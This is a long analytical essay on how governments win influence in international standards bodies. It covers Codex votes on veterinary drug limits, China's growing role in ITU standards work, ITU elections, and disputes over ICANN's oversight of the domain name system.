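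The chair first ruled that there would be no vote, but the United States kept pressing for one. Members decided by 64 to 54 to hold a secret ballot on whether to vote on adoption, then rejected a vote by 68 to 59, with 9 abstentions. Japan allowed ractopamine residues in meat but did not side with the United States, so the division was partly about the value of consensus.

A year later Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU asked for it to be secret. The Commission agreed to a secret ballot by 92 to 41. It then decided by 68 to 64 to proceed, with nine more governments in favor of a vote than in 2011 and four fewer against. It adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with 7 abstentions, as WHO announced in *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

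One switched vote would have made the tally 68 to 68, and the standard would have failed for lack of a majority. It would also have failed if two of the seven abstainers had voted no. Because the ballot was secret, nobody knows which governments were decisive. Secrecy frees a small country from pressure by a large trading partner, but it also means no government has to answer for its vote.

The exporters won with other countries' support. Only 27 countries permitted ractopamine residues, so at least 42 of the 69 votes in favour came from governments that did not. Some presumably wanted a limit they could check imports against, and others may have been defending the rule that Codex follows its scientists. American pressure may also have swayed a few, but this can't be confirmed because the ballot was secret.

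### What one vote changed

The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that in October 2012 EU agriculture ministers deplored the decision and stressed that their ban on growth promoters, including in imported meat, still applied. Alemanno and Capodieci predicted another endless transatlantic dispute at the WTO. No government had brought a WTO case over the ractopamine bans by the time Codex voted on zilpaterol in 2023. This may be because the United States had won the hormones case and the EU had still refused the meat.

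Smaller importers had less room to refuse the Codex limit. Taiwan, which belongs to the WTO but not to Codex, announced draft limits for ractopamine in imported beef about six weeks after the vote. The United States had been pressing Taiwan over its ban since 2008, so the Codex limit may only have given the Taiwanese government a respectable reason to concede. The limit probably helped the United States more against Taiwan than against the EU, which could ignore it.

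The exporters also got a standard stricter than their own law. Codex allows 10 parts per billion in muscle, while the United States allowed 30 in beef and 50 in pork, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. An American producer could meet the domestic rule and still exceed the limit of a customer that had adopted the Codex standard.

### Zilpaterol: a wider majority

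Zilpaterol, which the American company Merck sells as Zilmax, belongs to the same class of drugs and is used in cattle. JECFA found the proposed residues safe. In 2021 the chair of the veterinary drugs committee appealed for help in advancing the limits, but the Commission failed to advance them. In November 2022, 87 members voted to move them to step 5. Supporters then tried to skip to final adoption, which required a two-thirds majority to set aside the normal procedure. They needed 87 votes and got 84. The EU cast 27 votes on behalf of its member states, far more than the three-vote shortfall.

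The chair, Steve Wearne of Britain, and his vice-chairs consulted nearly 90 members over the following year. At the session in November 2023, Britain proposed a footnote to the standard that would allow countries to trade meat from treated cattle only by mutual agreement. China supported the idea because the footnote would have written its right to refuse the meat into the standard. Others objected that it would create second-class standards. The FAO and WHO legal offices had advised against footnotes of this kind, and the proposal failed. Members then voted 86 to 51 to advance the limits to the final step and 88 to 49 to adopt them, with 11 abstentions each time (Leprêtre 2024).

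| Session | Question | For | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1995 | Adopt beef hormone limits | 33 | 29 | Adopted |
| July 2011 | Hold a vote on ractopamine | 59 | 68 | Refused |
| July 2012 | Hold a vote on ractopamine | 68 | 64 | Agreed |
| July 2012 | Adopt ractopamine limits | 69 | 67 | Adopted |
| November 2023 | Adopt zilpaterol limits | 88 | 49 | Adopted |

The winning share rose from 51 per cent for ractopamine to 64 per cent for zilpaterol. If all 27 EU members voted against both drugs, opposition from the rest of the world fell from 40 governments to 22. The drugs were similar and had similar opponents, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the drop. Some developing countries that did not allow zilpaterol said they wanted a limit to control imports, and others hoped to use the drug later. Many members also argued that every procedure had been followed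 and that nobody had produced new evidence against the assessment.

Members accepted JECFA's conclusions on zilpaterol almost unanimously. Thailand and a few others thought the assessment covered too few of the tissues their people eat, but they did not dispute its quality. Separating risk assessment from risk management protected the finding in this case. Governments that disliked growth promoters could vote against the limits without claiming the science was wrong, and the side that lost could not rewrite the assessment before the vote.

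The separation had worked less well in the ractopamine dispute. The EU's own scientific agency disagreed with JECFA, and China submitted its own data, but neither the EU nor China could change JECFA's text, and the exporters could not use that text to force a decision. JECFA has now assessed rBST three times, and the proposed limits have waited at step 8 since 1995. The Commission again declined to adopt them in 2015, according to DairyReporter's *Consensus not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015).

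### Is voting good for Codex?

Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, warned in 2012 that Codex was becoming another politicised body. Burkard (2012), in *The Ractopamine Dispute in the Codex Alimentarius Commission*, feared that a habit of majority voting would undermine the universality of the standards and the Commission's legitimacy. A year after demanding a vote, the American delegation said that voting should be a rare exception.

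The case for voting is that under consensus a few governments with bans could have blocked a standard indefinitely, whatever the scientists found. A standard also helps countries that cannot do their own assessments, and they lose the most from a deadlock.

Voting has not stopped Codex from working so far. Members still adopt the great majority of texts by consensus, and 158 countries attended the 2023 session. But a majority cannot make the minority comply. The ractopamine standard has little effect in the two largest pork markets, and the long delay before its adoption gave both sides time to harden their positions. A vote is most useful when it follows real consultation and produces a margin that no single bloc can dismiss, as with zilpaterol. Even then, opponents will continue to ignore the standard, though other countries may use it as a reference.

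Under Codex's principles, members are to rely on science and also take account of "other legitimate factors", but they have never agreed how far that phrase goes. In 2023 the Commission paused work on guidance for applying it. The EU can therefore still defend consumer preference as a legitimate factor when exporters call it irrelevant.

### Codex after the American departure from the WHO

The United States completed its withdrawal from the WHO, one of Codex's two parent organisations, on 22 January 2026. It stayed in the FAO, the other parent, which was not on the White House's list of 66 bodies to leave. In a letter published by NASDA, the association of state agriculture departments, American farm and food groups had urged the government to remain in the FAO, partly because it administers Codex.

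The United States has stayed in Codex while leaving dozens of other international bodies. It hosted the veterinary drugs committee in Minneapolis in March 2026 and, according to the U.S. Codex Office's *Meeting of the Codex Committee on Residues of Veterinary Drugs in Foods* (2026), attends "as a member country of Codex". In July it took part in the Commission's annual session in Geneva, where it recorded a reservation about a vanilla standard. Codex standards help U.S. exporters, and a U.S. absence would leave the EU and China with fewer opponents. Commercial interest is therefore the likely reason it stayed, though the White House did not explain its choice, and its review of other memberships continues.

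The departure may affect the science more than the votes. Before the withdrawal took effect, Fortin, who teaches food law, warned in *What a U.S. withdrawal from the WHO means for its participation in Codex* that the EU, Russia and China would gain influence. Fortin also warned that without American scientists JECFA might reach conclusions that hurt American companies, such as a ruling against a hormone that American farmers use. JECFA is supposed to weigh evidence regardless of its experts' nationality, so a change of experts need not change its conclusions. But the WHO recruits the toxicologists who set the daily intake, and Washington now limits its contact with the WHO. The WHO has also lost a member that supplied about a fifth of its budget, and a shortage of money could slow the assessments even if no one intends it. At the July session, the WHO's Director-General asked members to invest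 in the systems that support the science.

About 600 delegates from 119 countries attended the Commission's 49th meeting, well below the 158 countries of 2023. They adopted every proposed standard, some with reservations, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (CAC49)*. The hardest argument was over an EU proposal to develop principles for assessing the risks of new foods, such as those made with new production technologies. Some members feared that importers would use the principles to justify new trade barriers, and some wanted ethical and environmental concerns kept out. The Commission did not approve the work but set up a group to look for gaps in the existing guidance and report in 2027. The EU chairs the group, and the United States is among the co-chairs.

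The secret ballot that members held that week was to choose a new host for the committee on fish. Spain beat South Korea to succeed Norway, which had led the committee for sixty years.

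## Holding the posts and writing the proposals: China and others at the ITU

Codex members compete for votes because a bare majority can adopt a food standard. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), governments vote to choose the leadership, but technical standards usually pass by consensus. A member can best shape a standard there by writing the first draft or holding one of the posts that drafts pass through. Chinese companies and ministries have done both on a scale that worries Western governments, whose companies dominated the same posts twenty years ago.

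### How a proposal becomes a standard

The ITU writes most of its standards in its standardisation sector, where companies and universities work alongside governments. The process begins with a written contribution, which may propose a new standard, correct an old one or comment on someone else's text. It goes to a study group, which covers a field such as optical networks or multimedia. Each study group divides its field into "questions", or research topics, and places related questions under a working party. In the study period that began in 2017, the sector had 11 study groups, 33 working parties and 129 questions, according to *The geopolitics of digital standards* (Teleanu, 2021), a study of China's role in standards bodies.

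When a study group takes up a proposal, it becomes a work item. Editors draft the text, and a rapporteur leads the discussion on the question it belongs to. The rapporteur is probably best placed to influence the content. The study group's chair runs the meetings and judges whether members agree, so the chair has more influence over pace and procedure than over wording. A vice-chair has less power than the title suggests, because most groups have at least five and almost any country that wants the post can have it.

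Under the quick approval procedure, a finished text becomes a standard unless someone raises a serious objection during a short comment period. A text that touches on policy or regulation is supposed to follow the slower, traditional procedure, in which the ITU formally consults governments and any one of them can block it.

The result is a voluntary recommendation. Like a Codex standard, it gains weight from a World Trade Organization agreement, in this case one that calls on governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. A country with few engineers may copy an ITU text into its national rules. Exovera's *A New "Great Game?"* (2022), a study the US Congress ordered, warns that governments may adopt a standard because of the ITU's reputation, without knowing who wrote it. The ITU removes the editors' names from the final text and shows the working papers only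 to members.

### Who holds the posts

In the 2001–2004 study period, American companies and agencies held 22 posts as chair or vice-chair of a study group or working party, and 60 as rapporteur. Chinese ones held one vice-chair post and three rapporteur posts. In the 2017–2020 period, which the pandemic extended into 2022, Chinese companies and agencies held 25 chair and vice-chair posts and 89 rapporteur posts, while American ones held 5 and 16. China was not the only one of the four countries in Teleanu's totals to gain posts.

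| Country | All posts, 2001–2004 | All posts, 2017–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 82 | 21 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 11 |
| South Korea | 11 | 56 |
| China | 4 | 114 |

China's lead is greatest where there is little competition. In the later period it held more than a quarter of all rapporteur posts but only two of the eleven study group chairs, the same number as Japan. From 2022 to 2024 it chaired one group. China's position is also weaker in the ITU's radio sector, whose work feeds into the binding Radio Regulations. American entities chaired the most working parties there.

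ITU's *SG13* lists the managers of Study Group 13, which works on future networks, for the current period, 2025 to 2028. The chair is Japanese, and the thirteen vice-chairs come from thirteen countries, including China and the United States. China also has one of the four working party chairs and two of the five working party vice-chairs, while the United States has none of these working party posts.

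China published its own figures in *创新驱动发展，合作共创繁荣*, a leaflet for its campaign to win a seat on the ITU Council, the body of 48 states that oversees the organisation between its main conferences. The leaflet counts 25 Chinese experts as chairs or vice-chairs and describes their work as "intellectual support". That count covers all three ITU sectors and the Council's working groups, whereas Teleanu found 25 in the standardisation sector alone. Unless the two counts use different definitions, China now holds fewer of these posts than it did in 2021. The leaflet also mentions more than 140 Chinese members, training for over 6,000 people from more than 90 countries, and the fifth-largest contribution to the budget.

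### Who writes the proposals

Chinese entities sponsored or co-sponsored 448 contributions to the study groups in 2012, or 29 per cent of the total. In 2021 the number was 1,055, or 53 per cent, while the American share stayed at around 10 per cent. These figures come from Exovera, a subsidiary of an American defence contractor, but are based on the ITU's own records. They imply that contributions without a Chinese sponsor fell from about 1,110 to about 920, which explains part of the growth in China's share.

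Both trends have causes outside the ITU. Local governments in China pay companies that take part in international standards work, which encourages some to split one proposal into several. Industry associations told the US government that uncertainty about American export controls had led companies to withdraw from standards groups that included blacklisted Chinese firms such as Huawei. The controls were meant to weaken Chinese technology companies, but they may have left those companies with less competition in writing the standards.

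Chinese contributions are concentrated in a few fields. In 2021 they made up 80 per cent of the total in Study Group 16, which covers multimedia and video surveillance, and 64 per cent in Study Group 15, which covers optical and home networks. China contributed nothing that year to Study Group 3, which deals with economic and policy questions. A government mainly interested in extending the ITU's political reach would probably not have ignored that group, which suggests that much of the activity is commercial.

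### New IP

The proposal that drew the most attention to China's role was nonetheless political. In September 2019 Huawei, the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's industry ministry submitted a paper called "New IP, Shaping Future Network" to the advisory group that reviews the sector's priorities. IP, the Internet Protocol, is the set of rules networks use to address and forward data. The sponsors argued that the existing network had problems with performance, structure and security, and that the ITU should take on the "top-down design" of a successor.

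They offered an outline rather than a draft standard. Addresses could vary in length, and each packet of data could carry a "contract" that equipment along the route would enforce. Many separate networks, connected by gateways, would replace a single network.

The organisations that run the present internet objected almost at once. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the current Internet Protocol, thought engineers could meet the same needs by developing it further. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, warned in an analysis that any router on the path could see which user was doing what. Austria and several other governments argued that the ITU should keep to telecommunications and leave the internet's architecture alone. Others pointed to the cost, since New IP was incompatible with today's equipment and would have to replace it or run beside it.

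A "shut-off protocol" alarmed critics most, because they feared it would let governments disconnect users. Huawei replied that the target of an attack would use the protocol to ask the attacker's network to stop the traffic, and that the proposal had nothing to do with internet governance. Teleanu adds that internet providers can already identify users and cut them off, so New IP would have made an existing kind of control easier.

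Huawei and others then asked two study groups to open four new questions on related ideas, now called "Future Vertical Communication Networks". Neither group could agree to approve the questions or to keep discussing them. The New IP plan went no further at the ITU.

Parts of New IP did return. Futurewei, Huawei's American subsidiary, sent the IETF a document on the problems of forwarding data in March 2020 and revised it three times by June 2021. In March 2021 Study Group 13 received proposals for a "polymorphic network", an architecture that its sponsors presented as a possible model for sixth-generation mobile networks. DFRLab's *China's bid to rewrite the internet's DNA*, a 2025 opinion piece, compares New IP to a zombie still lingering in the ITU's study groups, but names no current proposal. The return of these ideas is weak evidence of a hidden plan, because several of them predate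 New IP and engineers who believe in a design usually keep proposing it.

The United States was the reluctant state in this dispute. It and its allies wanted to stop the ITU, where only governments vote, from gaining power over internet protocols, while the Chinese sponsors of New IP wanted the ITU's mandate to grow. Both sides had money at stake. According to Lott's *How China became the standard maker* (2022), Chinese companies pay tens of billions of dollars in royalties, mostly to Western firms whose technology is built into older standards. Teleanu thinks New IP's most likely aim was to give Huawei a head start in a new market.

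### Facial recognition

In 2019 China Telecom proposed a standard for facial recognition in video surveillance to Study Group 16. The draft described how police could search for suspects, how hotels and railway stations could check identities, and how a shopping mall operator could trace the movements of frequent visitors. Systems that met the standard would extract facial features from pictures and video, store them in a searchable database, and compare whole libraries of images with each other.

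Critics, mainly from European countries, objected that such systems could pick out people by race or skin colour. The draft also did not clearly bar operators from selling the data without consent. More broadly, the critics argued that legislators, not a technical standard, should decide when surveillance is acceptable. Some accused China Telecom of hiding the proposal in a multimedia group, although that group had worked on video surveillance for years.

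The draft began under the quick approval process. Several governments argued that its policy consequences required the traditional process, and the ITU confirmed the change in June 2020. The working party dropped the proposal in April 2021, after several rounds of argument. A Huawei employee chaired the study group at the time, but holding the chair could not make up for the lack of consensus.

European governments stopped the proposal with "face recognition" in its title, but others with overlapping functions passed with much less attention. Teleanu found 33 work items related to surveillance in the same study period, all led by editors from Chinese companies, universities or other institutions. By November 2021 the ITU had approved 15, dropped two and was still studying 16. A 2019 recommendation describes a system whose users could submit a picture of a person and search large amounts of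 video for similar faces, clothes or body features. Another lists face identification as an optional function.

Western-led bodies have also standardised this technology. A joint committee of two other standards organisations, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, has adopted more than 100 biometric standards, some of which probably serve surveillance too. In 2021 the United States held seven of the posts that run the committee's subcommittees, the most of any country, while China held none.

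How much the ITU's surveillance standards matter depends on who uses them, and there is little public information on that. A company that sells cameras abroad can advertise that they meet a UN agency's standard, which may help it in countries that copy ITU texts into their own rules. But private firms were selling facial recognition before the ITU took up the subject, so blocking a standard does not keep the technology off the market.

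### Do posts produce standards?

The strongest evidence that posts and proposals matter comes from new fields. Exovera found that Chinese participants often wrote the first documents on a subject, such as the vocabulary, the reference design and the list of standards still to be written. Later authors tend to build on the definitions, so those who write them influence later proposals. For "smart cities", which use sensors and data to run services, Chinese editors led all the standards for measuring performance. China took the same approach at ISO, where it proposed a study group on smart cities and then supplied all the leaders of the working group that followed.

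The figures for approved standards are weaker evidence. Exovera examined 2,766 work items from 2017 to 2022, found that the ITU had marked only two "not approved", neither with a Chinese sponsor, and concluded that sponsoring more items amounts to getting more of them approved. But failed proposals are usually marked "discontinued", as the facial recognition draft was, or carried over into the next period, so the true failure rate must be higher. Chinese entities supported 23 per cent of all items, and 65 per cent of those that listed any supporters.

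Not every contribution becomes a standard. Some are corrections or comments, and only ITU members can see how much of a contribution reaches the final text. Other participants complain that many Chinese proposals are poor and solve no real problem, though some told Teleanu that the quality had improved. Companies can also ignore recommendations they don't like. Some ITU standards are essential, particularly those for optical fibre, which carries most international traffic, but others probably have few users outside the companies that wrote them.

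American critics believe that the Chinese government also controls how its companies vote. In *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, Schaefer and Pletka (2022) allege that Beijing told companies to block consensus on 5G coding, even against their own interests, and that delegates had to take phones into the voting booth to prove how they had voted. Lott repeats a similar report and adds that Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, was reprimanded at home after backing a proposal from the American firm Qualcomm over Huawei's.

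Lenovo cast its vote in 3GPP, an industry consortium that writes most mobile phone standards, rather than at the ITU. The vote shows that Chinese firms don't always act together, and that they may suffer for it when they don't. Bloc voting would achieve little in the ITU's study groups, which seldom vote. Participants in standards bodies told Teleanu that Chinese delegates rarely block anything, but Teleanu could not interview any Chinese participants.

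Western dominance in the early 2000s worked in much the same way. American firms held the posts because they had the technology, could pay engineers to attend, and expected to profit from the results. Americans complained at the time that European countries voted as a bloc to capture standards bodies. The United States still has more than half of the working group chairs at the IETF, where China has 3 per cent. The main difference is that the Chinese government is more closely involved, through subsidies, targets and, if the reports are accurate, instructions.

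A country can steer others by writing a standard that lets its own firms keep doing what they already do while others have to adapt. American and Chinese companies have both benefited from this. Holding the posts seems to help most when nobody else is interested. Fifteen surveillance standards passed, while New IP and the facial recognition draft failed once enough members had read them and objected. Opponents could do this without holding the posts, as long as they had delegates at the meetings.

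### Elections at the top

Most UN agencies elect one leader, but ITU's *Election process PP22* lists five elected officials: the Secretary-General, a deputy, and the directors of the radio, standardisation and development bureaus. Member states choose them at the plenipotentiary conference, held every four years. These officials manage staff and money and speak for the organisation, but they cannot adopt a standard.

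Houlin Zhao, a former Chinese official, was elected Secretary-General in 2014 with 152 of 156 votes and re-elected in 2018 with 176 of 178. He ran unopposed both times, and given those totals, most Western governments must have voted for him. In office, Zhao signed an agreement to support China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in developing countries. He also defended Huawei against security concerns and accused the United States of a "loser's attitude". The head of a UN agency is supposed to serve all its members, and Lott writes that this conduct led people to question his neutrality.

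It is harder to show that Zhao's position changed any standard. New IP and the facial recognition draft both failed while he was Secretary-General. He had also directed the standardisation bureau from 1999 to 2006, when Americans held 82 of the sector's posts and Chinese participants held four. China's role grew later because companies could afford to send engineers and the government paid them to attend.

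The 2022 election in Bucharest drew far more attention. *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (Communications Daily, 2022) reported that Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States defeated Rashid Ismailov of Russia by 139 votes to 25, becoming the first woman to lead the ITU and the first American since 1965. Tomas Lamanauskas of Lithuania beat candidates from South Korea and Samoa to become deputy. The United States and the European Union had coordinated closely, partly because of concern about China. But Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier and no Chinese candidate ran for the top post, so the result is weak evidence of how many governments wanted to limit China's influence.

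At the next conference, in Doha in November 2026, Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The United States, which was leaving dozens of other bodies, stayed in the ITU and supported her candidacy. Adel Darwish of Bahrain won the contest for deputy, which went to a third round, according to The Peninsula's *Bogdan-Martin re-elected ITU chief as deputy's election heads to third round* (2026). The bureau posts went to Seizo Onoe of Japan for standardisation, Eric Fournier of France for radio and Nele Leosk of Estonia for development. Leosk unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, which left no African among the five winners.

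China has none of the five posts either, but it and the United States both won seats on the Council and on the Radio Regulations Board, which interprets the radio treaty and handles disputes over satellites and frequencies. Russia won neither. It received 72 votes for the Council, and its candidate for the board received 58, behind the candidates from Azerbaijan (111) and Kazakhstan (70), according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026).

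The proposals that governments brought to Doha suggest that the fight over who governs the internet continues. Some governments wanted to involve the ITU more in internet addresses and domain name security, and others wanted to reopen the telecommunications treaty that had divided members at a 2012 conference. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, argues that the fight is fading and that the results favour an open internet. Alexander managed the American government's relations with ICANN for years and has reason to see the outcome as a success.

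Delegates agreed to work on protecting submarine cables, expanding internet access and developing standards for artificial intelligence. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement what happened to the disputed internet proposals. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the final acts. The ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users.

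## Choosing between forums: governments, ICANN and the ITU

The dispute at the 2026 Doha conference over who should oversee the internet's names and numbers is almost as old as ICANN. Some governments want the ITU, where governments vote, or another UN body to do it. The United States and its allies want to keep the work at ICANN, where governments only advise. Both sides are practising forum choice, which means moving an issue to, or keeping it in, the body whose rules and members suit them best.

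### What ICANN controls

Every device on the internet has a numerical address, and the domain name system matches names to those addresses. ICANN coordinates the top level of this system. It decides which endings exist, such as .com or .fr, and which organisation, called a registry, runs each one. Servers around the world copy a master list of all the endings, called the root zone. The list has to be the same everywhere, because if two versions gave the same ending to different registries, one web address could lead to two different sites.

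ICANN's power is therefore exclusive but narrow. It does not control what websites publish, and governments can censor them without its help. *Internet Domain Names in China* (Arsène, 2015) describes how Chinese internet providers block foreign sites by interfering with the directory on their own networks.

Many governments objected less to ICANN's decisions than to its supervision by the US government. ICANN worked under two agreements with Washington. A general agreement on how ICANN should develop expired in September 2009. Under the other, the US Commerce Department approved every change to the root zone, the list of top-level domains. In theory, Washington could have deleted another country's domain and made the websites under it hard to reach from abroad. It never did, and Arsène considers the risk more perceived than real. But no other government had this power, so the others had to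 trust the US not to use it.

American politicians sometimes treated ICANN as their own. Ermert (2009), in *Special Report*, recounts a congressional hearing at which they harshly questioned ICANN's Australian chief executive about how little time he spent at its Californian headquarters. His successor had run a cybersecurity centre in the US Department of Homeland Security.

Other governments had only the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which had more than 80 members by 2009. The committee could advise ICANN's board but had no vote on it, and the bylaws bar government officials from serving as directors.

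### The summit that left ICANN in place

The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. It was meant to focus on how poorer countries could benefit from the internet, but much of the negotiation was about who controlled its names and numbers. In Geneva the Chinese information minister, Wang Xudong, asked for "more participation and coordination by intergovernmental organizations". Russia, Brazil and Iran also wanted governments to have more control. The ITU was willing to help. In April 2002 Zhao Houlin, later its Secretary-General, had proposed that it support ICANN, which was then in difficulties.

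In June 2005 the United States announced that it would keep its role in approving changes to the root zone. Six weeks later the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay the proposed .xxx domain for pornography, after conservative groups had organised thousands of protest letters. The request gave critics evidence that the United States would use its oversight role in response to complaints from voters at home. That September the European Union, which had broadly supported the American position, proposed that governments share oversight of the domain name system.

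The Tunis agreement nevertheless did not change ICANN or its American contract. Governments agreed that they should all have an equal role in internet policy, and called for "enhanced cooperation" without defining it. They also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual meeting that is open to everyone and cannot make decisions. This suited the United States, which had accepted a forum for discussion but kept control of the root zone, over which it wanted no other government to have a say.

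China soon lost patience with the forum. In May 2009 a Chinese delegate argued that the forum should lead to intergovernmental talks, according to CircleID's *China Calls for End to Internet Governance Forum* (2009). A week earlier the European commissioner Viviane Reding had proposed that a "G12" of governments oversee ICANN. Despite their other disagreements, China and the European Commission both opposed having one government supervise ICANN alone.

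### Dubai, 2012

The next attempt used an existing treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, which set principles for international telephone traffic and had last been revised by the ITU in 1988. In December 2012, 151 member states met in Dubai to update the treaty and submitted 1,275 proposals, according to ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*. Arsène reports that China and other governments proposed transferring management of the domain name system to state-level organisations. The sponsors withdrew that plan during the conference.

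The new text kept much milder language, with short articles on network security and bulk unsolicited messages, and a non-binding resolution encouraged the ITU to play a part in internet governance. Opponents feared that the articles could apply to the internet as well as to telephone networks. Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)* explains that some also thought the treaty's definition of telecommunication, unchanged since 1988, was broad enough to cover internet traffic. CircleID's *WCIT-12 Disappoints, More Work to Be Done* (2012) observed that delegates had greatly weakened the contentious provisions, but that the objectors wanted nothing about the internet in the text.

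The ITU normally works by consensus, but delegates at the talks voted on a disputed passage about countries' right of access to networks, and a majority approved it. *WCIT Split After Split Vote on Internet Governance Resolution* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2012) reported that the vote ended both the debate and any chance of broad agreement on the treaty.

Eighty-nine states signed, among them China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore. Fifty-five did not, including the United States, the EU members, Japan, Australia, India, Kenya, Costa Rica and Colombia. Some accounts give the total as 151 rather than 144 because they include seven delegations that attended without the right to vote or sign. Some delegations that did not sign had not finally rejected the text and wanted to consult their capitals first.

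The British delegation said it had come to work for a revised treaty, "but not at any cost", as EDRi's *WCIT* records. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, had opposed the revision but correctly thought it unlikely to make a practical difference to the internet. The new regulations took effect in 2015 among the states that accepted them, while the others kept the 1988 version, leaving two sets of rules, as Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* had expected. ICANN continued to run the internet's names and numbers. Two ITU expert groups later discussed another revision but could not agree on whether it was needed.

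The majority in Dubai won the vote but gained little, because most of the companies that ran the internet were based in states that had not signed. The opponents did better by negotiating for two weeks, obtaining a weaker text, and then refusing to be bound by it. The United States had joined the negotiations to limit what the ITU could do, and it later did the same over New IP.

### China's empty chair at ICANN

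China sent nobody to ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC) from 2001 to 2009 because it objected to the name Taiwan used there. The two sides settled on "Chinese Taipei". *Composição do GAC* (2009), a list of the committee's members from June 2009, includes both China and Chinese Taipei, and the GAC's *Draft Executive Minutes* (2009) show that both attended the Seoul meeting that October. Russia, another leading critic of ICANN, attended only as an invited country.

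The absence harmed China less than might be expected, because its engineers kept attending. Qian Hualin, from the state-sponsored body that runs .cn, sat on ICANN's board from 2003 to 2006. Specialists from China, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea jointly worked out how domain names could use Chinese characters, and ICANN drew on their guidelines for its 2003 policy. One Chinese researcher told Arsène that government officials criticised ICANN because they did not understand it well and wanted to keep control.

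China also had an alternative to negotiating. From 2000 its registry offered domain endings in Chinese characters that worked only through servers in China. ICANN could hardly assign the same endings to anyone else without provoking a conflict, so China had in effect reserved them without asking. But a Chinese company that wanted foreign customers needed an address that worked abroad. In November 2009 the registry applied to ICANN for .中国 (".China"), and ICANN added it to the root zone in time for the 2010 World Expo in Shanghai.

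ICANN kept a single worldwide list, and China got the domain ending it wanted on its own terms. Membership let China pursue its aims in the committee as well as in the engineers' working groups, but its official position did not change. A 2010 government white paper stated that each country's internet falls under its own sovereignty and that the UN should have the full role in managing the internet internationally. *A history of Chinese Global Internet Governance* (Negro, 2019) found that Chinese participants considered the ITU a more credible coordinator than ICANN but were ambivalent about taking part in either.

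### How advice gained weight

The GAC's advice has never bound the board, but the bylaws require the board to take it into account. If the board plans to act differently, it must tell the committee and explain why, and the two must then try in good faith to find a solution that both accept. Rejecting advice therefore takes more work than ignoring it would, and anyone who wants to challenge the decision can examine the board's written explanation.

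In 2009 ICANN was preparing to admit hundreds of new domain endings and wanted objectors to follow a standard procedure and pay fees. William Dee of the European Commission rejected the idea that governments should "get in line with everybody else". Ermert reports that he wanted any government opposed to a future .sex or .gay to be able to block it by telling the board no. The request came from a democratic bloc that often criticised censorship elsewhere, but it would have given every GAC member a veto over what anyone in the world could register.

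The .xxx dispute tested the existing rules. ICM Registry, an American company, applied for the domain ending in 2004, and the board agreed in June 2005 to negotiate a contract. After the United States asked for a delay, the GAC told the board in March 2006 that several of its members were "emphatically opposed" on public policy grounds. The board turned ICM down in March 2007 by nine votes to five. ICM went to an independent review panel, which ruled two to one in February 2010 that the board had not applied its own documented policy neutrally and fairly. In March 2011 the board approved .xxx by nine votes to three, with four abstentions, and published its reasons for going ahead although several governments still objected.

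The .amazon dispute began a year later, when the retailer Amazon applied for its own name. Brazil and Peru objected that the name belonged to a region and its peoples. The United States blocked consensus in the GAC in April 2013 but stood aside that July, and the GAC then advised against the application. Under the rules for new endings, consensus advice created a strong presumption against approval. A committee of ICANN's board rejected the application in May 2014.

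Amazon also went to independent review, and in July 2017 the panel found, again by two to one, that the board had deferred to the governments without judging for itself whether they had a good public policy reason. In the talks that followed, the eight countries of the Amazon basin wanted a share in running the ending, while the company offered to set aside some names with cultural meaning for the region. The board accepted the company's proposal in May 2019 over the countries' objections, and .amazon went into the root zone in 2020.

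In both cases, governments delayed the application for years, but the applicant eventually won. The reviews mattered more than the GAC's lack of a vote, because they forced the board to have its own reasons. A small company without ICM's persistence or Amazon's money might have given up, so the GAC's advice probably carries more weight than these two outcomes suggest.

### The United States lets go

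In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the extent of American surveillance online. This made American supervision of ICANN harder to defend, and Brazil called an international meeting on the internet's future. In March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it would give up its supervisory role if the people and organisations involved in ICANN could agree on a replacement. It would not accept a plan that replaced it with governments or an intergovernmental organisation, a condition aimed at the ITU's supporters.

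The United States thus chose the forum as it was leaving. It gave up a power that no other government had, on the condition that no group of governments would inherit it. The condition also answered critics in Congress, who feared that authoritarian states would take over. According to the Internet Governance Project's *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), which introduces a history by Milton Mueller, Senator Ted Cruz led Republicans who fought the transfer in its final stages and lost. A federal judge refused four US states' request to halt it, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

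Much of the drafting concerned ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). In 2014 ICANN had proposed that its board could reject the committee's advice only by a two-thirds vote, instead of a simple majority. DCA Trust, an applicant for the .africa domain, urged the board to drop the idea in *DCA Trust Strongly Urges ICANN Board Not to Adopt the Proposed Amendment* (CircleID, 2014). The company had an interest, since the GAC had already advised against its application. The Daily Signal, then the Heritage Foundation's news site, objected more generally that if the GAC decided by majority vote, as some governments had suggested, authoritarian states could pass advice that the board would struggle to overturn.

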